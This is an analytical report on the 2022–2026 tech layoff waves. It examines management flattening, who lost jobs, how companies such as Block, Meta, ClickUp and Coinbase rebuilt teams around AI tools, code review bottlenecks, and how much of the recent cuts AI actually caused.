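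If the number of individual contributors stays the same, a 15% higher ratio of individual contributors to managers means 13% fewer managers (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). NBC Boston reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Amazon could cut as many as 14,000 manager positions, which, at 13%, implies that it had about 107,000 managers. The estimate is easy to confuse with the October 2025 layoffs, which also came to about 14,000 jobs but included many engineers and recruiters.

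### What flattening does to the number of managers

A company with 4,096 individual contributors and a span of 4 direct reports per manager would need layers of 1,024, 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 managers. The table compares that with wider spans.

| Span of control | Layers of management | Managers | Managers' share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 6% |

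Raising the span from 4 to 8 people per manager removes 780 managers, more than half of them, and shrinks the whole company by 14%. Doubling it again, to 16, removes only 312 more.

Companies rarely publish how many managers they have, but surveys of the number of direct reports per manager are fairly common. Dividing one by the average number gives managers' rough share of all staff, because everyone except the chief executive reports to one manager. Pave (2026), which sells software and data for setting pay, found an average of 5.8 direct reports per manager at companies with more than 1,000 employees. That average implies that managers make up about 17% of staff, close to the share at Google in 2023.

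By the same arithmetic, a limit on layers can be less drastic than it sounds. Coinbase had about 4,300 employees left after its May 2026 layoffs, if the 700 people it cut were 14% of the total. They would all fit into the five layers that Armstrong allows below himself and the chief operating officer if managers averaged just over five direct reports each. His suggestion that leaders have 15 or more direct reports would change the company much more, because four layers would then be more than enough.

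### How to test the claim

A layoff can remove hundreds of managers without singling them out, so the test is whether their share of the cuts exceeds their share of staff. If managers are 15% of staff and 20% of those laid off, they are losing jobs at 1.33 times the average rate. If they are 20% of both, the company shrinks but managers' share of staff stays the same.

Comparing the two waves requires knowing managers' share of layoffs and their share of staff in each. For example, managers could make up 20% of a company's layoffs in both waves. If each manager has four direct reports during the first wave, managers are 25% of staff and lose their jobs at 0.8 times the company's average rate. If each has eight by the second wave, managers are 12.5% of staff and lose their jobs at 1.6 times the average rate.

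Counting job titles that contain the word "manager" can also overstate how many managers were cut. A product manager decides what a product should do, and a programme manager coordinates projects, but many people in both jobs manage nobody. When Microsoft cut jobs in Washington state in May 2025, about 349 of the people affected had programme management in their titles. Microsoft classified only about 16% of them as managers, according to Halverson in *Hit hardest in Microsoft layoffs?*

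### Who lost their jobs in the first wave

Pave's *Dissecting the 2022 Layoff Landscape* (2022) found that companies laid off managers at a slightly lower rate than employees overall. It covers companies with more than 50 US employees that cut between 5% and 30% of their staff in a single day. From May to August, these companies cut 12% to 13% of their employees on average. They cut 11% of managers, about 0.9 times the average rate, and 14% of professional staff. They cut recruiters at the highest rate, more than 20%, since a company that stops hiring needs few of them. They also cut 16% of customer support staff and 14% of office management staff, but less than 10% of software engineers and product managers.

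In *How much have 2022 layoffs affected engineers vs. other departments?*, Lerner found a similar pattern in lists of laid-off employees from 36 companies. Almost half of the recruiters and other human resources staff had lost their jobs, but only 10% of the engineers had. People chose whether to add their names to the lists, so Lerner used LinkedIn profiles to correct for departments where fewer did.

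Her figures for sales staff are hard to reconcile. Salespeople made up 20% of everyone laid off, the largest share of any group, but she also calculated that only 4% of salespeople lost their jobs. Since the companies laid off 19% of all their employees, both figures could be right only if about 95% of their workforce had been in sales. The data therefore show that many salespeople lost their jobs in 2022, but not whether they were more likely than their colleagues to lose them.

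The pattern changed in 2023, when the largest companies were making their deepest cuts. *The layoffs are here for those who chose to 'learn to code'* (Mayer, 2023) cites data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, showing that software engineers made up 14% of employees at tech companies but nearly 20% of that year's layoffs. Reyhan Ayas, an economist at Revelio, said companies had moved from cutting the people who would do future hiring to cutting those who worked on current products.

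Managers' share of layoffs was also high in 2023. Middle managers accounted for 31.5% of US layoffs that year, up from 19.7% in 2018, according to VCPost's *Middle Managers at Risk of Being Laid Off* (2024). The figures cover all industries and come from an analysis for Bloomberg by Live Data Technologies, an employment-data company. The analysis defined middle managers as non-executives who oversee employees (Dawn, 2024). The share was almost 50% when everyone at manager level or higher was included, according to Entrepreneur.

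Calculating managers' layoff rate from these percentages requires knowing what share of the workforce they made up. If that share stayed about the same between 2018 and 2023, their relative risk of a layoff rose by 60%. This is the largest documented increase, and it occurred by the end of the first wave.

### Who is losing their jobs in the second wave

The best evidence on individual companies comes from WARN notices in Washington state, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters. The notices list the job titles a company is cutting. Halverson covered Microsoft's notices, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, covered Amazon's in October 2025 and early 2026.

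| Layoff | Jobs cut in Washington | Software engineers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2025 | 1,985 | 817 (41%) | under 17% |
| Amazon, October 2025 | 2,303 | over 600 (26%) | over 500 (22%) |
| Amazon, January 2026 | 2,198 | the largest group | no total, but many senior titles |

Microsoft had said it wanted to flatten management, and its employees expected middle managers to be among the hardest hit. One software engineer who lost her job told Halverson she had asked her organisation's leaders few questions about the coming layoffs because she didn't expect to be affected. If managers were 17% of Microsoft's staff, as at a typical large company in Pave's data, they lost their jobs at or slightly below the average rate.

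Amazon's October cuts are harder to judge. Measured against the same 17%, managers lost their jobs at about 1.3 times the average rate. But GeekWire counted "manager-level titles", which may include people who manage nobody. Amazon may also have had more managers than a typical company. It has roughly 350,000 corporate employees, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington*. If the 107,000 managers implied by the Morgan Stanley estimate were all corporate employees, they would make up 31% of corporate staff, and managers would have lost their jobs at only 0.7 times the average rate. Some of those managers probably run warehouses, so 0.7 is likely too low.

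Amazon's January notice seems to target managers more. GeekWire pointed to a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" roles in the software and product teams, and CRN found directors of finance, software development and research science on the list. Without a total, though, we can't tell whether Amazon cut managers at a higher rate than the engineers below them.

The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that companies are now cutting people who coordinate work, whether or not they manage anyone. In December 2022, Revelio Labs' *Workforce Insights Wrapped* (2022) identified project managers as the employees least likely to lose their jobs in a layoff. In May 2025, product and technical programme managers made up about 30% of Microsoft's cuts in Washington, according to Fortune (2025). An executive in the Windows group told staff that the company would have more developers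 for each product manager, which a layoff can achieve only by cutting product managers at a higher rate than developers. At least at Microsoft, this fits what The State of AI wrote about "coordination-heavy" roles.

Cuts to other occupations differ less clearly between the two waves. Recruiters and support staff have been targets in both. Amazon's October 2025 cuts fell particularly hard on recruiting and engineering, according to Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025). Salesforce's cut to its support team is the best-known case among support staff, but they were already losing their jobs at an above-average rate in 2022. Sales and marketing staff mostly escaped Microsoft's May 2025 cuts, though Amazon cut advertising sales jobs that October.

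Across all US industries, managers made up 11% of people who were unemployed because of a layoff in the first quarter of 2026 and 9% of the workforce, according to Gallup's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026). The difference is not statistically significant, and the survey doesn't count laid-off managers who had already found new jobs. Tech workers were clearly at higher risk, making up 13% of laid-off workers but only 6% of those with jobs.

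### Are there fewer managers?

Layoffs are only one way to reduce the number of managers, so changes in the total matter too. HR Brew's *Middle managers are getting exorcised from org charts* (2025) reported that the number of managers at US public companies fell by 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025, while the number of executives fell by 4.6%. The figures come from Live Data Technologies via the Wall Street Journal. They probably first appeared in an article by Chip Cutter and Lauren Weber, which The Dangerous Economist's *The Biggest Companies Across America Are Cutting Their Workforces* (2025) excerpts.

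Cutter and Weber also reported that public companies had reduced their white-collar workforces by 3.5% over three years. The number of managers therefore fell about 1.7 times as fast as white-collar employment overall. This made companies only slightly flatter. If managers had been 20% of white-collar staff at the start, they would have been 19.5% at the end.

Most of that fall also happened before the second wave. In December 2024, Allwork.Space (2024) reported a drop of about 6% from the height of pandemic hiring, again using Live Data's figures. Becker's Hospital Review's *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks* dates the start of that drop to the end of 2021, a few months before the 6.1% series begins. The two calculations are not exactly comparable, but together they suggest little further fall in the first five months of 2025.

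Newer figures from Live Data cover only product management. In June 2026, US tech companies employed 28% fewer product managers than at the 2022 peak, according to Mind the Product's *What the data tells us about tech and PM lay offs* (2026). The number of directors in product management fell by 35% and the number of vice-presidents by 38%. Senior roles, which usually involve managing others, therefore declined more than the rest of the profession. Because the comparison starts in 2022, it combines both waves of layoffs and the year between them.

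If companies are removing managers faster than other staff, the remaining managers should have more direct reports. Pave found that managers and senior managers averaged 4.9 direct reports in 2026, up from 4.4 at the end of 2023. That means about 10% fewer managers for the same number of reports. The company with 4,096 individual contributors would still need six layers of managers.

In *Span of Control*, Harter reports that the average number of people reporting to each manager in Gallup's data rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. But the median has stayed at five or six, because most of the increase came from a small number of teams with at least 25 people. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that individual contributors per manager rose from just over three in 2019 to nearly six at 8,500 small businesses that use the payroll company Gusto, though few of those businesses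 are likely to resemble Amazon or Meta.

ADP Research's *Are teams getting bigger?* (2025) found that the average team in the tech industry instead shrank from 6.6 people in January 2019 to 5.3 in May 2025, based on payroll records for more than 300,000 people at companies with at least 250 employees. This would mean that managers' share of tech staff rose from about 15% to 19%. Software teams within tech companies grew by 6.5% in the last two years of that period, or less than half a person per team, but they were still smaller than before the pandemic.

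ADP suggests that removing managers may be harder than announcing plans to do so, partly because middle managers often help decide which jobs to cut. Smaller companies may also not be following the largest ones. ADP's data show that the flattening announced in 2023 and 2024 had not spread through the tech industry by May 2025. The data end that month, before Amazon's two large rounds of layoffs and the events of 2026, so the pattern may have changed since.

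### Managers who stay without a team

A company can also flatten its hierarchy by moving managers back into individual contributor jobs. Suppose it has 1,000 managers and 6,000 individual contributors, and wants to raise the number of individual contributors per manager by 15%, from 6 to 6.9. It could dismiss 131 managers, move 114 managers into individual contributor jobs, or hire 900 more individual contributors. Moving managers takes fewer people than dismissing them because each move changes both sides of the ratio. Amazon's announcement that it had beaten its target therefore doesn't show how many managers lost their jobs.

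Meta offered some managers this choice in 2023 and appears to have moved engineering managers into individual contributor jobs again in 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reported that some former supervisors at US public companies had moved into jobs without direct reports, often against their will. At small companies, much of the change came from attrition. Nich Tremper, an economist at Gusto, told Axios that these companies often left a manager's job unfilled and gave the team to another manager.

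A manager who becomes an individual contributor drops out of Live Data's count of managers but is not counted as laid off. If the company lays off the same person a year later, the layoff counts as the loss of an individual contributor. Managers' share of layoffs can therefore understate how many people have lost management jobs.

Press reports often don't distinguish between eliminating management jobs and laying off managers. HR Brew wrote that Google had reduced its "management headcount" by 35% in a year, but the figure refers only to managers of very small teams. A company can eliminate many of these jobs by merging teams and giving their former managers other work.

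### Gartner's forecast

In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structures and eliminate more than half of their middle management positions. The forecast covered all industries, and many articles about the second wave have cited it. As of December 2026, Gartner does not appear to have published how many organisations did this.

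In a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers, according to CNBC's *Middle managers are getting laid off*. But that 41% would include people whose companies removed only one layer of directors and did so without using AI. In May 2025, Slack-Jorgensen noted in *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* that middle managers were still a growing share of the US labour force.

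If one in five companies halved its middle management and the others changed nothing, the total number of middle managers would fall by about 10%, assuming companies of equal size, and the average span would rise by about 11%. The increase in Pave's data, from 4.4 to 4.9, is also about 11%, but it started almost a year before Gartner made the forecast. Pave's average could also have risen this much if every company had widened its spans a little and none had halved its middle management.

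Gartner described much larger cuts to managers than Amazon's target required or Microsoft made. Amazon's target ratio of individual contributors to managers required at most 13% fewer managers if the number of individual contributors stayed the same. Microsoft laid off about 3% of its staff in May 2025. Even if managers made up 17% of those cuts companywide, an upper limit based on Washington, and only a tenth of all employees, Microsoft cut about 5% of its managers.

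The part of the forecast about AI is even harder to confirm. Generative AI can draft memos, write status reports and summarise meetings, tasks that take up much of a middle manager's day, but Fortune (2025) found it unclear whether this was why Amazon cut jobs in October 2025. Blumenfeld reported that Andy Challenger said the January 2026 round seemed to result more from overhiring and the removal of layers than from AI.

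## How are teams rebuilt around AI-assisted work?

Middle managers pass information up and down the company, assign and check work, settle conflicts and develop the people who report to them. A company that removes them still has to get this work done. Companies rebuilding teams around AI mostly plan to have software pass on the information and senior individual contributors do much of the rest. The table shows who or what takes over the work at four of these companies, including ClickUp, a project-management software maker that cut 22% of its staff in May 2026.

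| Manager's task | Who or what takes it over | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | AI tools | Block, ClickUp |
| Setting priorities and assigning work | Senior individual contributors, AI tools | Block, Meta |
| Checking work | Whoever directs the AI agents | ClickUp |
| Settling conflicts | Nobody in particular | Block |
| Developing people | "Player-coaches", who also do hands-on work | Block, Coinbase |

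### Block's case against hierarchy

A few weeks after Block's layoffs, Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha, an adviser at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. Munis (2026) summed up its forecast as the complete extinction of middle management. The essay argues that companies have hierarchies because they need to move information. One person can manage only about three to eight others well, so a large organisation needs layers, and every layer slows the information down. Spotify, Zappos and the games company Valve tried flatter structures. Dorsey and Botha think such experiments fail at scale because nothing other than a hierarchy could carry the information.

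Dorsey and Botha believe AI can now tell Block's employees what each team is building and what is holding it up, so employees would consult it instead of a manager. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their decisions, code and plans leave written records. Software would use these records to maintain a current picture of the company, which Dorsey and Botha call a "world model". A second model, built from payment data, would show what customers need. If the software tried to put together a service for a customer and found a piece missing, it would add that piece to the list of things to build.

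Most people at Block would be individual contributors. A "directly responsible individual" would own one problem, such as the loss of a certain kind of merchant, for perhaps 90 days, and could take resources from any team to solve it. Player-coaches would write code or design products while helping colleagues improve.

The argument is convincing for status meetings and progress reports, but managers also make choices that better information doesn't settle. Two people with "full authority" to take resources might want the same engineers who work on lending in the same month. The world model could show them the conflict, but Dorsey and Botha don't assign anyone to decide who gets the engineers. They concede that the software can't sense trust or "the feeling in a room", and they leave ethical and high-stakes decisions to people. They also expect parts of the plan to break before they work.

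### Smaller teams at Coinbase and ClickUp

About a month later, Brian Armstrong used similar language to describe Coinbase's new structure, writing in his layoff email of "rebuilding Coinbase as an intelligence, with humans around the edge aligning it" (Armstrong, 2026, *Coinbase's 14% Cut*). He too wants managers to be player-coaches, some with 15 or more direct reports. Managing that many people leaves less time for hands-on work. Weekly half-hour meetings with 15 people take seven and a half hours, almost a full working day, before the manager has read anyone's work or written any code.

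*Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026) reported days before the layoffs that ClickUp's 1,300 employees worked with about 3,000 AI agents. Zeb Evans, the chief executive, requires staff to take questions to an agent trained to stand in for him before they contact him. Another agent reads his email and project dashboards and picks out what he needs to know. Arianna Young, who works in marketing, built an agent to organise online seminars and went from running one a month to six. It once sent her colleagues urgent alerts about confirming a moderator because she had told it the task was important.

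At ClickUp, every AI agent has a human owner who makes sure it works and answers its questions. A chart lists the agents, their owners and what each agent costs to run. Agents can't delete anything or merge code into the live product. The company has therefore kept a good deal of supervision and assigned it to people who previously managed no one.

Evans wants three kinds of employee, according to The Next Web's *ClickUp cuts 22 per cent of staff*. "Builders" direct coding agents, "system managers" automate their own jobs and then look after the automation, and "front-liners" spend nearly all their time with customers. He promised salaries of up to $1 million to people who achieve a "100x impact". Before the layoffs, he had told Lazzaro that employees who greatly speed up a workflow get more pay. When she asked for specifics, ClickUp pointed to a scheme, started in 2022, that makes about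 five awards a month.

### Meta's pods and its 7,000 transfers

Meta made the most ambitious plans, called Project OT (Organization Transformation), which Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up at a retreat in January 2026. According to a Reuters investigation described in Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, *The Pulse*, teams of three to five people would use AI to do the work of teams of 10 to 20, and many existing teams would shrink by 60% through layoffs and transfers. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* adds that engineers, designers and product managers would increasingly become general "builders", and that "agent-assisted analysis" would help set each day's priorities. Particle News reports that a 1,000-person group in Reality Labs tried out small pods, with job titles such as AI Builder and AI Pod Lead.

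Meta moved 7,000 employees to new groups in a May 2026 restructuring. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) names four of these groups. Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator develop agents to do tasks that employees do now. Central Analytics measures productivity, and Meta had not yet explained what the fourth, Enterprise Solutions, would do. Many of the 7,000 therefore went to work on tools that might later make smaller teams possible.

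Gergely reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to the much humbler work of labelling data for AI training. Some had knowledge that their old teams couldn't replace. Hours before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round in November. Meta told Reuters that it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario in the planning exercise, according to Arise TV.

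### One feature, two teams

Suppose customers of an accounting program want to export their invoices to a spreadsheet. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how such a request usually becomes software. Developers write up the task and agree on what it requires. One of them writes the code in a separate copy of the program, saving related changes in batches called commits. The developer then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to inspect the work before they merge it into the main version. The feature reaches customers in the next release.

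The older team below follows that process. The rebuilt team is a composite of ClickUp's roles, Coinbase's one-person teams and the review practices of a company discussed in the next part.

| Stage | Older team | Rebuilt team |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A product manager studies the requests and ranks them | A builder has an agent analyse the requests |
| Design | A designer and engineers agree on how it should work | The same builder decides |
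| Assignment | A manager gives it to a developer | The builder gives it to a coding agent |
| Code | The developer writes it | The agent writes it and the builder corrects it |
| Review | A colleague reads it and asks for changes | An AI reviewer comments, and a colleague may approve it without comment |
| Release | The team merges and ships it | A person merges it and the team ships it |

The rebuilt team saves time mainly because a product manager, a designer and a developer no longer wait for one another. But any of those three might have noticed that customers needed something else, such as a direct link to their bank. In the rebuilt team, the builder may be the only person who thinks about the feature before the review, and sometimes even during it.

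### More code, but few more releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the closest study of a company making this change, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

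AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first, and the gain grew with use, reaching 46% by April 2026 on their main estimate. Two alternative methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

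The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, had the largest percentage gain, at 86%, which fits the idea of the player-coach. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, which is still small next to an engineer's salary.

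The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022. In older ones it was only 12%, which was not statistically significant, so large companies whose main products rely on old code may benefit less. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on tool spending, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound.

Pull requests are an intermediate step toward a finished product. Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

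| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Each stage combines what the AI produced with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. If the AI's output *X* and human effort *H* count equally, that value gives a stage's output as

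*Y* = [(*X*⁻³ + *H*⁻³)/2]^(−1/3).

When human effort and the AI's output are both set at 1, the stage's output is also 1. If the AI's output rises to 2.8 while human effort stays at 1, the stage produces only 24% more. Even unlimited code would raise its output by just 26%. The equal weights are a simplification, but the general lesson doesn't depend on them. Once code is plentiful, a company gains more by speeding up the people who handle it than by producing more code.

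Counting releases could understate the benefit, because one release may now contain more features. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four marketplaces. The data don't cover software that companies build for internal use, where small improvements might matter more.

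### Review and coordination as bottlenecks

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By those figures, about nine times as many pull requests as before went without human review.

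The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than similar work by the same person.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, fell slightly, which is the best evidence that AI can take over some of the checking. But reverts per developer rose by about 40%, because each developer made more pull requests. Reverts also miss faults that nobody noticed. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures are coarse and could miss other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain.

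Other organisations also review AI-assisted code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, so a few prolific people may explain it. In open-source projects more widely, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review.

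Coordination has a similar problem, because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of changes. Ten changes in progress at once form 45 pairs that might conflict, while 25 form 300. A smaller team has fewer people to consult, but the changes still have to fit together. Software can detect many technical conflicts, but when two features serve incompatible purposes, someone has to choose between them, which was often a manager's job.

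Evans agrees that more code can create a bottleneck, and dismisses companies that celebrate 500% more pull requests. He thinks the best engineers become far more productive with AI, while everyone else who uses it slows them down. His solution is to keep fewer people and pay them more. In contrast, He et al. recommend planning for review as carefully as for writing code, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human.

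### Fifty people to one manager

Meta's Applied AI Engineering team started with as many as 50 employees per manager, according to Fortune. A manager with 50 employees would need 25 hours a week to meet each of them for half an hour. The management scholar André Spicer told Fortune (2026) that, according to research, the right number is about seven employees per manager. He thinks AI might make flat structures easier to bear by assigning tasks and counselling employees. Zappos abolished managers altogether in 2015 but eventually brought them back.

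Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that by June the unit had 6,500 people and was in open revolt. Even Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief who had promoted the reorganisation, called it "atrocious". Staff had other grievances besides distant managers. Engineers resented being drafted to label data, and more than 1,000 Meta employees signed a petition against software that recorded their mouse movements to train AI. We therefore can't tell from the revolt how much harm the wide span of control did by itself.

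Meta's later decisions are more informative. In September it asked some individual contributors in the unit to become managers again, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026). Tronco (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that the company had spent the previous year telling managers to code. Meta may have had several reasons to change course, but it probably wouldn't have asked for more managers if 50 people per manager had worked well.

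Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reports that Janelle Gale promised staff in May that smaller teams would "make us more productive and make the work more rewarding". Gergely accepts that a small team of very experienced people can work faster, but he argues that responding properly to urgent faults takes a rota of at least six engineers. In a team of four, each would be on call every fourth week, and one holiday and one illness would leave two people to do everything. He blames Meta's upheaval for a run of failures, including one that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the owner's email address. It is not known whether a larger team would have caught that fault.

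The harm to training may take longer to appear. Junior engineers learn when colleagues correct their work, and a builder who spends the day with agents gets less correction. Code review used to provide some, but authors learn nothing from an approval without comments. Evans says people who automate their own jobs will always have a job. That may reassure his current staff, but ClickUp's design depends on experienced people who can judge an agent's work, and it is unclear where the next generation will learn to do so.

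### What the first wave redesigned

Companies also reorganised in 2022–2023, but mostly by moving teams and changing reporting lines. When Meta cut 11,000 jobs, it combined a voice and video calling unit with other messaging teams and created a division for difficult engineering problems, The Star's *Execs* (2022) reported. The flattening that followed in 2023 came amid complaints that teams duplicated one another's work and that some managers had only one or two direct reports, according to Fortune (2023). Uber gave similar reasons for its cuts in 2026. When ClickUp cut 10% of its staff in July 2023, Evans cited efficiency and preparations for a stock-market listing, according to Jobbi.

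None of these changes altered how teams took a feature from request to release. Meta could hardly have built its AI pods in 2022, because at that time GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, could only suggest code as a developer typed.

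## How much of the 2025–2026 wave did AI cause?

AI has probably taken over the work of only a small share of the people laid off in this wave. It contributed indirectly to many more of the cuts, because companies wanted money for data centres or expected AI to make staff unnecessary later. Nobody has the data to estimate either share reliably. The best-known counts record the reasons employers give, and most academic research measures hiring, employment or unemployment across the whole economy, not layoffs in tech.

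### Four routes from AI to a job cut

AI caused a job cut if the company would have kept the job had AI not existed. The table shows four ways this can happen, using a customer-support team of 100 people as an example.

| Route | What happens to the team | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the task | AI agents resolve 40% of enquiries alone, and the company cuts 40 people | The agents were resolving those enquiries before the cut, and service is no worse after it |
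| AI lets fewer people do it | AI drafts replies, each person handles 25% more enquiries, and 80 people are enough | Output per person rose among staff who used AI, but not among similar staff who didn't |
| The budget goes to AI | The company cuts 20 people to pay for chips, and customers wait longer | Internal budgets trade salaries for AI spending, and teams that hardly use AI lose people too |
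| Managers expect later gains | The company cuts 20 people because it expects AI to do their work next year | The cut came before the tools were ready, and the remaining staff had more to do |

The second wave has plausible examples of each. Salesforce's support cuts fit the first row, and Meta's May 2026 layoffs fit the third. Block's finance chief described something close to the fourth.

Productivity research makes the second route plausible as well. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports that workers with AI tools produced 15% to 30% more in field experiments. A company with a fixed amount of work could then manage with 13% to 23% fewer people, which is more than the 10% that Meta and Atlassian cut. But these companies had a growing amount of work. If Meta's work had grown by 28%, as its revenue did, a 30% gain in productivity would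 have allowed it to cut only about 2% of its staff. The review also found that traditional companies often reorganised very little, even when individual employees got more done.

### What employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts across all industries since 2023. It records the reason the employer gives, which is not an independent measure of what drove each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

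| Period | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 together | about 17,000 | under 3% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | about 5% |
| 2026 (to November) | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The 2026 total comes from Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). The November figure comes from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which also gives a running total of 214,218 since 2023. Subtracting the figures for 2025 and 2026 leaves about 17,000 for 2023 and 2024, so employers very rarely named AI in the second half of the first wave.

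AI is still not the most common reason employers give for job cuts. Lichtenberg's figure of 130,531 cuts for market and economic conditions is lower than the AI total, but it appears to stop in October. Employers attributed 33% of November's cuts, or about 25,000, to those conditions, which would bring the total to about 155,000.

These figures can give only an upper limit on AI's share of tech cuts. Tech companies announced 6,949 cuts in November for any reason, so at least 14,000 of that month's AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, were in other industries. If all the remaining AI-attributed cuts of 2026 had been in tech, AI would account for 72% of the sector's announced cuts. The true share is probably well below that. For example, Block's cuts may be counted in Challenger's separate fintech category.

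The companies' own explanations suggest a lower figure. The main layoffs announced in 2026 and Oracle's fall in headcount total about 60,000 jobs. Block, Coinbase and Cloudflare, which linked their cuts to AI's effect on the work itself, account for about 10% of these. Including Oracle's entire fall in headcount raises the share to 45%, although AI was only one of Oracle's stated reasons. Meta and Atlassian, which cut jobs to fund other investments, account for another 16%.

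### Why the count jumps around

Job cuts attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October 2026. AI tools improved throughout those months, so the count cannot be a direct measure of what AI can do.

Part of the explanation is that a large employer may spend a year planning job cuts and then announce them all at once. The November figure looks like an example. CFi.CN reports that Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030 relies on automation. Blumenfeld puts November's job cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, at 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan may therefore account for most of the month's AI-attributed cuts. If the plan covers 15,000 jobs and the company cuts them evenly over four years, that is about 310 jobs a month.

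Insurers announced another 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record for the industry. One of them, Allstate, plans to reduce staff as part of a programme to use AI more efficiently. Andy Challenger told Giella that the mix of companies citing AI as a reason for cuts had changed, with consumer goods makers and insurers joining technology companies.

The drop also appears over longer periods, when large one-off announcements should matter less. Employers attributed 24% of their announced cuts to AI from January to July and 6% from August to October. The monthly average for all cuts fell by about a third between the two periods, while the average for AI-attributed cuts fell by more than 80%. Either the companies most willing to name AI had already made their cuts by the summer, or employers had become less willing to name it. A similar drop occurred a year earlier, when the cumulative count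 of AI-attributed cuts rose by only 142 in December 2025, from 54,694 to 54,836.

The yearly totals do rise, but it's unclear from them whether AI is causing more layoffs or executives are just naming it more often. Naming AI could become a habit once a few well-known companies have done it and others have copied the wording.

### The case for AI washing, and the replies

Executives have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Blaming AI makes a company look ahead of its competitors and spares executives from admitting that they overhired. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, called some of the announcements spin, "the kind of thing investors want to hear". He argues that AI can replace single tasks but not entire jobs, and that people who predict mass unemployment know what the tools could do but "have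 no idea what work looks like". Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

The shares of companies that attributed layoffs to AI trailed the market in the Financial Times analysis, so investors have not rewarded the explanation much. Executives may still have given it to please investors if they did not know beforehand that the shares would lag.

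AI can cause a layoff without doing the work of the people laid off. Zhao, another expert CFO Brew interviewed, thinks many current layoffs are about moving resources. A company might cut staff on one product to fund another in which it plans to use AI more heavily, whether or not AI could do the jobs of those who left. If the company says this openly, it is honestly attributing the cut to AI. If it claims that AI is doing their work when it only wanted to free up money, AI still caused the cut, but the company is misleading people about how.

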